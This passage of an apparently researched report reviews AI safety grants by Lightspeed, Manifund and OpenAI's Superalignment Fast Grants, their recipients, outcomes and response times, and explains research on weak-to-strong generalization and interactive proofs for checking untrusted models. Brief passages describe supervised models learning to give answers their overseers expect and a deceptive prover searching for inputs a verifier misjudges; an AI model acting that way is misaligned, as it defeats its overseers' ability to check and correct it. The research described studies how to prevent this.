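Bloom decided to switch to sparse autoencoders because they find components that people can often understand. He first asked Abramovitch and Mavrides, who both agreed. A donor with a fixed list of promised results might have made the mistake of holding him to the original plan. Neel Nanda, who mentored him through MATS, also supported the change. Bloom had previously defended working independently, though he knew Nanda thought he would learn more at an organization. His experience suggests that Nanda was right about the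 value of a mentor.

Bloom estimated that training each sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, took about 12 hours at $3 an hour, or $36. He wrote his own training software. In early 2024 he announced on his Manifund page that he had released autoencoders for every layer of the model's residual stream, along with the code and advice on training them. He considered them the best released publicly since Anthropic's work on the subject. But he warned that a model performs worse when its real activity is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the components miss something the model uses.

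The software became SAE Lens, now a common tool in interpretability research. Bloom also worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open models. He also worked with Neuronpedia, which began as an idea for a game and now lets people explore such components online. Manifund reports in its 2026 appeal to donors that Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

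Manifund credits its grant with SAE Lens and Gemma Scope, but at least two other programs share the credit. MATS provided a mentor, and Lightspeed gave Bloom a further $52,000, which he expected to cover another six months. Gemma Scope came out in the summer of 2024, when Lightspeed's grant was probably supporting him. Lightspeed's table lists that grant as a study of trajectory models, a project he had left by early 2024, so a search for outputs matching that description would miss his most useful work.

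### Manifund's 2025 review of its grants

Jesse Richardson reviewed six grants soon after joining Manifund in 2025. He picked three he liked and three he considered poor fits for regranting, so the six can't show how often Manifund's grants succeeded. He described his opinions as "low-confidence, hot takes". He assessed whether regranting had done something that other funders couldn't easily do, such as act early or use a regrantor's private knowledge of a person, and not the broader question of whether the projects were good.

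His three favorites were Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a survey of AI safety research. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, had been run part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker and Hubinger gave it a total of $37,000. Its Substack then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and by 2026 it had five full-time staff. Richardson was particularly impressed that ChinaTalk had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. Becker had argued that philanthropists avoided China partly for political reasons, which would explain why such a promising project lacked money.

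The survey was Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an update of an earlier guide to who was working on what. Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000. Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly gave $9,000, and the public proposal brought in another $12,000 from other donors on the site and $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. The survey came out in December 2024 and received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous one. Leech didn't produce the polished version for policymakers that the larger budget was meant to cover, and put the extra money toward the next edition. Richardson would still have supported the grant knowing all this, but Nanda was less convinced that it was a particularly good one.

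The three grants that Richardson criticized were much larger, totaling $550,000. All three seem to have been made between January 2024 and March 2025. If so, they made up almost half of what regrantors gave in that period.

Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark. Richardson objected that the proposal revealed very little, that Epoch already had large funders, and that benchmarks can help companies train more capable models. When he made the grant, Aschenbrenner had already acknowledged that the pilot might fail, but pointed out that Epoch's other money wasn't for this project and that benchmarks are expensive to make. He thought good benchmarks would help policymakers by making forecasts of AI progress more credible. Because the details were confidential, outsiders can't easily tell which benchmark the grant paid for or whether Richardson's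 worry was justified.

Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to *AI Frontiers*, a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. He later became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson liked *AI Frontiers* but saw little reason to fund it through regranting. Donors can give to the center directly, so those who fund a regrantor presumably want help finding projects elsewhere.

Hendrycks disputed the choice of example because *AI Frontiers* had launched only two weeks earlier. He suggested that Manifund look instead at a similar grant that had had more time to produce results. That grant provided $190,000 in January 2024 for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge. A PhD student and an undergraduate led the project and used the money to pay expert consultants. Manifund now considers the benchmark the standard test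 for methods that try to remove such knowledge from AI models. Its success supports Hendrycks's judgment of projects close to him, but doesn't explain why those projects needed a regranting program, as Richardson had asked.

Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that works on managing AI risks. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing, and noted that it had several other funders. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few AI policy groups to have had any influence in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy, which limited its funding options. This is a good answer to the point about other funders, but it doesn't address the worry about growth. Gleave had raised that worry himself when he made the grant, and evidently thought the risk worth taking.

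Manifund's 2026 appeal includes the hazardous-knowledge benchmark among its successes, but none of the three criticized grants. Their absence is only weak evidence about how they turned out, because Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past grants and featured six of the top eight, and the three grants were more recent than most of those on the list.

Austin Chen of Manifund noticed that Richardson's poor fits were all large grants to established organizations, each made by one very busy regrantor. Chen didn't think this made them bad grants. Perez's projects support that view, since they also received a large sum from one busy regrantor and produced several substantial papers. Chen's pattern may help Manifund decide where regranting adds value, but it doesn't predict well which research will succeed.

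### Smaller grants to individuals

Manifund's favorite small grant is the $7,200 that Becker gave Robert Long for five weeks of work on AI consciousness. About a year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Eleos has since raised more than $2M and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before the model's release. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", but he was already a leading expert on the subject, and five weeks of funding can explain only a small part of what he did afterward.

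Grants that Manifund doesn't advertise tend to have less detailed records. Lucy Farnik asked for help with salary during an interpretability PhD, for a project on discovering AI models' hidden goals. Manifund's transaction record shows a withdrawal of $1,590. In a progress update, Farnik described studying sparse autoencoders at MATS under Nanda and invited people new to the field to help with experiments. Farnik's closing report adds only that all the money went toward salary. Farnik was clearly active, but the grant was too small to have paid for much of the work, and Lightspeed also gave an interpretability grant to someone named Farnik.

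Kunvar Thaman raised $8,500 of the $15,000 goal for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, a proposal to study how the components that the autoencoders find combine to produce complex behavior. Manifund still listed the project as active in December 2025, but as Farnik's forgotten paperwork shows, that label is not a reliable sign of whether the work is finished. The project has no established output.

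A third grant, from Gleave, was $10,500 for an introduction to singular learning theory. Manifund's review of 2023 gives only the recipient's first name, Matthew, but he appears to be Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. It isn't clear whether he finished the introduction, but he seems to have gone on to do original research in the same field. As an independent researcher, he worked on one of Timaeus's main papers, about the stages in which transformers learn, and he later joined Timaeus.

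## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants: recipients and research

OpenAI's grants were larger than most of those from Lightspeed and Manifund, but their recipients are harder to identify. OpenAI made about 50 grants, of which six can be identified. Five went to academics and one to a website, and none clearly went to an independent researcher. Research that credits the grants includes a theory of weak-to-strong generalization that other researchers have built on. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the program in May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear whether they had won.

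### How many grants OpenAI made

The University of Virginia reported that OpenAI had funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or about 1.9%. One of the grants, for $200,000, went to Yu Meng, a computer scientist on the university's faculty. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of proposals, the number funded or a list of recipients.

If OpenAI spent the full $10M it had announced on the 50 grants, the average grant was $200,000. Grants could range from $100,000 to $2M, so at most two could have been for the maximum, and the other 48 would then have averaged $125,000. Most recipients probably got between $100,000 and $300,000. OpenAI's student fellowships provided $150,000 a year, and at that rate an average grant would have supported one student for 16 months.

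Competition was much stiffer than at Lightspeed, which funded about 16% of requests. The minimum grant was $100,000, so the 2,700 proposals must have totaled at least $270M, or 27 times the budget. But applying was easy, because OpenAI told applicants to keep the main application short and let them join several proposals for different projects. Many proposals may therefore have had little chance. Habryka estimated how many Lightspeed applications deserved funding, but nobody has published a similar estimate for the Fast Grants.

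A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the program's money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5M.

### Who received them

Apart from Meng's, four of the six awards are known from acknowledgments in papers. Three of those papers are on subjects OpenAI had asked for. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student model can outperform its teacher. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests whether models that learn to judge easy problems can help solve hard ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies how a weak but trusted model could check the work of a stronger one.

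*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is about policy instead. One of its many authors, "RS", thanks Stanford Data Science and OpenAI for a Superalignment grant. The initials and university fit Rylan Schaeffer, whom the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab lists as a computer science PhD student. The grant seems to have supported Schaeffer rather than this paper, so the paper is weak evidence of what research OpenAI meant to fund.

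The remaining award went to Neuronpedia, which Manifund had also funded.

| Recipient | Type of recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Yu Meng** | Professor, University of Virginia | University announcement |
| **Lang and colleagues** | Researchers at MIT and Northwestern | Acknowledgment |
| **Team behind *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*** | Academic team, including a Google PhD fellow | Acknowledgment |
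| **Hammond and Adam-Day** | Computer scientists at Oxford | Acknowledgment |
| **Rylan Schaeffer (inferred)** | PhD student, Stanford | Acknowledgment under initials |
| **Neuronpedia** | Independent website | Neuronpedia's funding history |

The list therefore includes one professor, one PhD student, one website and three academic teams. The teams' papers don't show which member held the grant, and students may have held some of the grants. For example, the governance paper credits a British doctoral studentship for supporting "LHa", apparently Lewis Hammond.

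These six grants are 12% of the total and not a random sample. Universities have press offices that announce grants, but independent researchers usually don't. Searching acknowledgments finds people who write papers and thank their funders, and a search that starts from weak-to-strong theory will find a lot of it. Some of the other 44 or so grants may well have gone to independent researchers. Meng's $200,000 is the only amount known for certain, so it is unclear how the other 98% of the money was divided.

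### The experiment behind the grants

OpenAI's interest in weak-to-strong generalization came from an experiment it published in December 2023, the month it opened the grants. At least five people, including Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever, are credited on both the experiment and the grant announcement. The experiment is now dated because it used models from the GPT-4 family, but it shaped much of the research that followed.

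Training an AI assistant on people's judgments works when people can tell good answers from bad ones. It may fail if a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can check. Researchers couldn't study people supervising superhuman AI directly, because no such AI existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore replaced the people with a weak model. Their method had three steps:

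1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its labels contain many mistakes.
2. Train a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak and strong models the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

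where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model from step 3. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, gets 60% and recovers nothing.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, though by how much depended on the task.

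| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| **22 language tasks** | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| **Chess puzzles** | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training through a series of intermediate models |
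| **Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer** | About 10%, and rarely over 20% | Further training on the replies without the weak labels |

Burns and colleagues got the biggest improvement by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own prediction, even if its supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes made results worse, when the two models were of similar strength.

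The chatbot task gave the worst results. It is also the most relevant to safety, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. The researchers concluded that the usual training methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further progress. They presented their improvements as a demonstration that progress was possible, not as methods ready for use.

They also found signs that students learned to copy their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up these errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more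 capacity to learn them.

The comparison with human supervision is imperfect in two ways that may make the results look better than they are. GPT-4 had learned from text in which people did these tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out abilities it already had. Nobody has written text at a superhuman level for a future model to learn from. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might learn to give the answers their supervisors expect. That is an easier shortcut to learn than imitating the odd mistakes of a small language model.

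### A theory of how students correct their teachers

Burns and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious why their student models should outperform their supervisors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan offered an explanation in May 2024. They acknowledged partial support from the OpenAI grant. OpenAI had promised its decisions for mid-March, so the three had probably started work before they received any money.

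They considered a teacher that labels some examples, sometimes wrongly, and leaves others unlabelled. In one example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. Researchers had found that a student trained on such labels could, surprisingly, correct some of the teacher's mistakes and do well on reviews the teacher hadn't labelled.

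Existing theory guaranteed neither. For this example, one earlier result limits the student's error rate to

P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T),

where P(S) is the share of reviews with a label, P(T) is the share without one, and α is how often the labels are wrong. Suppose the rule labels 20% of reviews and is wrong about 10% of those. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8, or about 0.87. It guarantees only that the student will be wrong no more than 87% of the time, when guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

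Lang and colleagues got a more useful guarantee by taking into account which examples resemble each other. For example, the rule wrongly labels the review "Incredible that anyone paid to see this" as positive, but correctly labels "Horrible that anyone paid to see this" as negative. The two reviews mean nearly the same thing, and a student that recognizes this will tend to give them the same label, so it can't copy the mistake without getting the second review wrong.

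Their central assumption, which they call expansion, is that mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbors. Write B for the mislabelled examples and A for the correctly labelled ones. For any large enough group U of examples in B, the neighbors of U must satisfy

P(neighbors of U | A) > c · P(U | B),

where c is a constant. The neighbors' share of A therefore has to be more than c times the group's share of B.

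For example, suppose 100 negative reviews are labelled, ten of them wrongly, and c is 0.5. The ten mislabelled reviews then have more than 45 neighbors among the 90 correctly labelled ones. A student that always gives neighbors the same label will disagree with more than 45 training labels if it copies the ten mistakes, but with only ten if it ignores them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favors the student that ignores the mistakes. The same reasoning applies to unlabelled reviews that have correctly labelled neighbors.

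Earlier theories of this kind required the student to give the same answer to both examples in nearly every pair of neighbors, and no real student does so for every pair. Lang and colleagues required only that the student usually does. If a student gives different answers on 2% of neighboring pairs, then for at least 90% of examples, its answer differs from the one it gives on no more than 20% of their neighbors. With this weaker requirement, the theory applies even to models that an adversary could still fool with carefully chosen inputs.

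The explanation also accounts for failures. A student model that only counts words can fit the rule perfectly by learning "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else. It learns nothing beyond the rule because it can't recognize which reviews mean the same thing. A student that starts with a good representation of meaning does much better on the same labels. This fits OpenAI's hope that a strong model already contains much of what its supervisor is trying to teach.

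Researchers can check the theory's main assumption on a finite sample of data. Lang and colleagues did so and found evidence that it held, though they described their experiments as limited in scope. The harder problem for superhuman AI is that the supervisors' mistakes might not have correctly labelled neighbors. If people consistently misjudge a whole class of questions, a student model can agree with them on all of those questions without contradicting any of its other labels.

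Other researchers soon took up the theory. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) used it to derive results about which kinds of training data produce the effect, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still cites it. Work on the subject has also grown well beyond the original paper. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing weak supervisors, cites at least four theoretical papers on weak-to-strong generalization from the 2025 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS. This is a good result for a grant that may have been around $200,000 and paid for only part of the work. But the citations mostly show that the theory has been useful to other theorists, not that it has made any AI system easier to supervise.

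### From easy problems to hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* considers a more hopeful version of the supervision problem, in which people can't check an AI's hardest work but can check easier work of the same kind. A model that learned to judge solutions to easy problems might also be able to judge solutions to hard ones.

The researchers tested this on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to score them, using only problems from the three easiest levels. The first model then wrote many solutions to each problem, including the hard ones, and the researchers used the evaluator's scores to choose among the answers. Giving more weight to answers with higher scores worked better than picking the most common answer, especially on hard problems. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters improved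 even the answers of a model with 34 billion.

They found something similar in programming. The table gives the share of problems that Code Llama, a model with 34 billion parameters, solved completely.

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on all levels, one attempt** | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| **Trained on easy problems, one attempt** | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| **Trained on easy problems, evaluator picks from 16 attempts** | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |

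With an evaluator trained only on introductory problems, the model solved about 14 more of the 300 interview problems, nearly doubling its success rate. The competition result is much weaker evidence, because the number solved rose only from one to three out of 100.

The team also used the evaluator's scores as a reward for further training. Its best mathematics model reached 34.0% accuracy overall, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems of every level. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, which could be due to chance. One training method did just as well with only easy problems, and worse when hard ones were included. The evaluator was therefore more useful for choosing among a model's existing solutions than for training it to solve harder problems.

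It is also unclear how far these results apply to safety. A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so the researchers could measure whether the evaluator was right. There may be no such test for questions such as whether a plan is safe. The researchers acknowledged that they had tried only certain datasets and model sizes, and the models were small even at the time.

OpenAI deserves only limited credit for this paper. It first appeared in March 2024, a few weeks after applications closed, so most of the work must have been done before the grant. The acknowledgments also list a Microsoft research program and several other funders.

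### Checking the work of an untrusted model

Hammond and Adam-Day approached supervision through interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover and decides whether to believe it. In their main example, a strong AI system has written code that a weaker system couldn't have written, and the weaker system has to decide whether the code does what the customer asked.

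A verifier can check more by asking questions than by reading a single proof. Suppose a prover claims that two drawings of points and lines show different networks, not the same one drawn twice. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, scrambles the drawing and asks which it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

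In a valid system, the verifier must usually accept a true claim, and it must usually reject a false one whatever the prover does. The second condition makes the idea attractive for safety because it doesn't assume that the prover is honest. It is also much stricter than what machine learning usually aims for. If a verifier judges 99% of programs correctly, a deceptive prover could still search for programs in the other 1%.

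In the usual theory, people design the questions, but Hammond and Adam-Day wanted neural networks to learn them so that the method could work on tasks too vague to specify formally. They put earlier proposals and several new ones into a single mathematical framework and compared how much a verifier could check with each under ideal conditions.

| Method | Provers | Exchange | What the verifier could check in theory |
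|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier prover-verifier game** | 1 | One message, then a decision | NP: problems with a short proof that is quick to check |
| **Debate** | 2, competing | Many messages | PSPACE: problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory |
| **Neural interactive proof (new)** | 1 | Many messages | PSPACE |
| **Version with two provers (new)** | 2 | Many messages | NEXP: problems whose proofs may be too long to read |

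Hammond and Adam-Day also proved that the earlier one-message game has a flaw. Even when a valid way of checking exists, the verifier's best strategy may not be valid, and a valid strategy may not be the best one. Training the verifier to win could therefore produce one that a prover can fool. Kirchner and colleagues had recently used the same game to train language models, with encouraging results. The new methods avoid the flaw in theory, and Hammond and Adam-Day tested them on a simple graph problem and on checking code with language models.

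The theory gives an upper limit, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right questions. Evidence from the related method of debate is mixed. Hammond and Adam-Day point to a study by Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate beat a single AI adviser but did little better than letting the judge decide alone. Debate brought a much larger improvement in the experiment that Perez supervised. One possible reason for the difference is that Kenton and colleagues hadn't trained their models to debate.

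Like the other two papers, this one had support from others besides OpenAI. The researchers thank both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Superalignment program, and OpenAI separately gave them free use of its models. But they published in December 2024, nine months after the awards were due, so the grant could have paid for a large part of the research.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had announced the grants and said he was excited to have made them happen, also left OpenAI.

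OpenAI later closed other safety teams too. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor.

Grantees had reason to worry, because besides funding them, OpenAI had planned to invite them to a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and hold office hours where they could discuss their work. It also hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year if the program went well. A student who started a one-year fellowship in April 2024 would have spent nearly all of it without the team that created the program.

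OpenAI's announcements, press coverage of the team's closure and the grantees' papers don't show whether the closure affected the grantees. OpenAI's finance staff could have kept making payments without the team. The acknowledgments from July and December 2024 contain no complaint, but they don't show when the money arrived or whether OpenAI paid all of it. The office hours were more vulnerable because they depended on alignment researchers having time for outsiders. There is also no sign that OpenAI renewed the fellowships or held a second round of Fast Grants. It may have abandoned the program because the people who backed it had left, or it may never have intended to repeat it, since it had said only that it hoped to continue the fellowship.

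### What OpenAI funded later

In 2026, OpenAI resumed funding outside alignment research but let others choose the projects. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5M (about £5.6M) to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research* (2026) dates the announcement to February, the month OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. If the commenter was right about Schmidt's share of the Fast Grants, the $7.5M was more than OpenAI had put into its own program.

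The fund pays for work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, usually in grants of £50,000 to £1M. OpenAI argued that outside researchers should explore ideas that might matter if today's main methods stop working, while companies focus on research that needs their largest models. OpenAI had no say in which projects the fund chose. Its money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed, so it didn't have to judge thousands of applications again.

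The UK AI Security Institute had started the fund in July 2025 with more than £15M. It announced another £12M along with the first 60 awards, bringing the total to £27M. OpenAI contributed nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, so both of the Fast Grants' donors also supported this fund.

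The Alignment Project also supports some of the same kinds of research. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which proposes using interactive proofs to supervise AI, acknowledges the project's support. The paper can't be traced to OpenAI's contribution because the fund pools money from many donors.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is closer to the original student fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced it on April 6 as a pilot program for outside researchers, running from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it would weigh research ability more heavily than formal qualifications, which could help people without a university post.

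The fellowship lasts less than five months, compared with a year for the Superalignment fellowships, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, dataset or benchmark by the end. The Fast Grants were for research on controlling superhuman AI, whereas the fellowship also covers existing systems, with subjects that include privacy, serious misuse and the oversight of AI agents. Its short length suits a new test of current models better than a theory like that of Lang and colleagues, which might take longer to develop and even longer to prove useful.

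The announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into OpenAI's treatment of safety, which reported that the company had closed its safety teams. The Next Web questioned whether paying outsiders could replace research inside the company. Outside researchers can develop theory and study public models, but without access to OpenAI's internal systems, they can't examine its unreleased models or change how it trains them.

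## Whether the grants were fast and whether they changed what happened

Lightspeed seems to have taken at least 33 days to answer most of its applicants, longer than the Long-Term Future Fund's median of 29 days. Manifund could be quicker once a regrantor had decided to support someone. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its response times.

It is harder to tell what the grants changed. More than a third of the money that went through Manifund in 2023 reached people and organizations that Lightspeed also funded. In the best-documented case, Timaeus, early money probably let the team start a few months sooner.

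### How long Lightspeed took

Lightspeed had promised answers within 14 days on early grants and around the start of August 2023 on everything else. On July 29, it emailed the more than 200 people who had applied for both an early grant and the main round. One of them quoted the email in a comment on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Lightspeed wrote that the time for early grants was over and that the full evaluation would finish in two to three weeks. It expected to send final decisions on August 14 and money by the end of the month.

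Applications closed on July 6, so even the last applicants should have heard about early grants by July 20. Habryka later recalled, in the comments on the forum post *Uncommon career advice*, that Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks. It may have written to people separately before the July 29 email. But if that email was their first answer, applicants had waited at least 23 days, and anyone who applied on the first day had waited 52.

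The main decisions came a little sooner than the email predicted. The applicant who quoted that email, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, was still waiting several months later, and Habryka found that an email sent on August 8 had bounced. If other applicants heard that day, Lightspeed took 33 to 62 days, depending on when they had applied. August 8 was about a week after the deadline, which fits Habryka's memory that decisions went out at the deadline or perhaps a week or two after it.

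Some applicants waited longer for approval. The 27 recipients who got nothing in the first tranche may have been turned down in August and approved later, on a date Lightspeed didn't announce.

The fast track may not have reached many individuals. The early money came from speculation grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's table lists speculation grants for six Lightspeed recipients, all organizations. None of the 50 rows that seem to name a person includes a speculation grant, though the table may omit some early grants.

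A member of the LessWrong team thought the name "Lightspeed" should mean money within about 24 hours, and suggested "Quite Fast Grants" instead.

### The Long-Term Future Fund as a baseline

The Long-Term Future Fund's 29-day median, for the 16 months to April 2023, probably understates how long serious applicants waited. Bergal and colleagues report acceptance rates that imply the fund rejected about a quarter of applications at first glance, presumably quickly. If the median includes those rejections, applications that needed proper evaluation typically took longer than 29 days.

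Some people waited far longer. One applicant commented on a forum post by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) that they had applied at the end of April and still had no answer after four months and two emails. The fund apologized for the delay and for missing the emails. Another commenter knew an applicant who hadn't heard that the fund was putting some grants on hold.

The best comparison would be with the fund's median for the summer of 2023, when Lightspeed was also making its decisions. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers that period but doesn't give that median. Lightspeed may well have been faster than the fund was by then, even though it was slower than the fund's earlier median.

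Grantees also had to wait for payment after a decision. When Bergal and colleagues wrote their report, the Long-Term Future Fund had paid $12.16M of the $13.0M it had recommended. The unpaid grants included $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner. Over the next 11 months, the fund paid 85% of what it recommended. Some of the difference may be grants that people turned down. The only known payment date for Lightspeed is its forecast of the end of August, 56 days after applications closed.

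### Manifund and OpenAI

Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after a regrantor and a recipient had talked. Manifund (2025) later claimed that it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation "when needed". That is the time for urgent grants, not the average time, and the claim describes the program two years after its launch. In its review of 2023, Manifund judged that its turnaround times were much better than other funders', but it gave no figures.

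The grant to Timaeus provides a rough check on speed. Hoogland and colleagues' Manifund proposal linked to their research plan, which they had published on July 12, 2023. Their first money came in August, at most about seven weeks after the proposal and possibly much sooner.

By the time of Manifund's review, recipients had withdrawn $1.62M from the site, compared with $2.06M sent to projects. Recipients choose when to withdraw their money, and regrantors had made many of their grants in the last two weeks of December, so the $440,000 gap doesn't mean that Manifund was slow to pay.

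For applicants who didn't know a regrantor, the longest wait could be to find one, and quick payment was little help to those who couldn't. People submitted 150 projects through Manifund's open call in 2023, but Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated themselves.

OpenAI's decisions were due by March 17, 2024. By July, researchers were thanking it for grants in their papers, so it had chosen some recipients by then. These acknowledgments don't show when OpenAI notified or paid them.

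| | Promised answer | Evidence on decisions | Evidence on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lightspeed, early grants** | 14 days after applying | Habryka recalls keeping the promise, but the July 29 email casts doubt on this | None |
| **Lightspeed, main round** | Around the start of August 2023 | At least one decision sent August 8; some rejections reversed later | Forecast for the end of August |
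| **Manifund** | Under two weeks after a conversation | At most seven weeks from research plan to money for Timaeus | Under a week when needed, by its own account in 2025 |
| **OpenAI** | By March 17, 2024 | Some awards made by July 2024 | None |
| **Long-Term Future Fund** | Not compared here | Median of 29 days to respond | 94% of recommended money paid by the time of its report |

### Why a reliable date can matter more than a quick answer

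*Uncommon career advice*, written by someone who had closed an AI safety nonprofit partly to avoid having to apply for funding again, argues from that experience that certainty matters more than speed. It considers a 35-day wait worse for someone who expected 30 days than an 85-day wait for someone who expected 90. A published median helps little, because an applicant who has waited five days longer than the median can't tell whether something has gone wrong.

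Lightspeed did fairly well by this standard. It gave applicants a date, told them when the date moved, and sent each of them a link showing the status of their application. The author thought the decisions took much longer than expected but that Lightspeed handled the delay very well. Manifund helped the Long-Term Future Fund with the same problem by building a status page for applicants in less than two weeks.

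Several grantees told the author that they found the process so unpleasant that they never reapplied. Some left their projects or the field. They got in touch after the nonprofit closed, so they are not a representative group. But if their accounts are right, a slow funder can lose people whose work it wants to support.

A grantmaker replied that fixed rounds would cause problems too, because some of the most valuable grants need a very quick answer and some applications take far longer to judge than others. The author agreed that people sometimes need money fast and suggested separate funds for them.

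### Grantees with money from both Lightspeed and Manifund

At least eight grantees seem to have received money from both programs.

| Grantee | Lightspeed total | Lightspeed first tranche | Through Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATS, including MATS London** | $580,118 | $185,300 | $190,000 |
| **Apollo Research** | $277,169 | $239,500 | $335,000 |
| **Long-Term Future Fund** | $197,659 | $69,600 | Amount unknown |
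| **Holly Elmore, AI moratorium campaign** | $88,900 | $69,900 | Amount unknown |
| **Lantern Bioworks, cavity-preventing bacteria** | $72,000 | $0 | $40,600 |
| **Lucy Farnik (inferred)** | $60,000 | $60,000 | $1,590 |
| **Joseph Bloom** | $52,000 | $0 | $51,400 |
| **Timaeus** | $29,400 | $0 | $143,200 |

Even without the two unknown amounts, these grantees received about $762,000 through Manifund, or 38% of its 2023 grant money. They received only 14% of Lightspeed's money.

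There may be more overlap. Lightspeed recommended $20,000 for "Khan AI Debate Oversight", and Khan is the first author of the debate paper that Perez supervised, probably with Manifund's money. Lightspeed also recommended $50,900 for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", and Timaeus studies developmental interpretability.

Many of Manifund's grantees had other sources of funding. Apollo Research had already raised $2M from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Manifund says it finds its grant to Apollo less exciting for this reason. Being funded twice doesn't make either grant wasteful, though. Bloom used one grant after the other, and organizations usually need several donors.

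Timaeus, Bloom and Lantern Bioworks received nothing in Lightspeed's first tranche. Lightspeed's evaluators may have ranked them too low for its original budget, in which case Manifund paid for work that Lightspeed would not have funded in that tranche. But Lightspeed had also asked applicants to update or withdraw their requests if they found money elsewhere. If the evaluators didn't fund the three because Manifund had already paid them, Manifund's grants mainly freed Lightspeed's money for other people. Lightspeed's internal evaluations might show which explanation is right.

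### How much difference early money made to Timaeus

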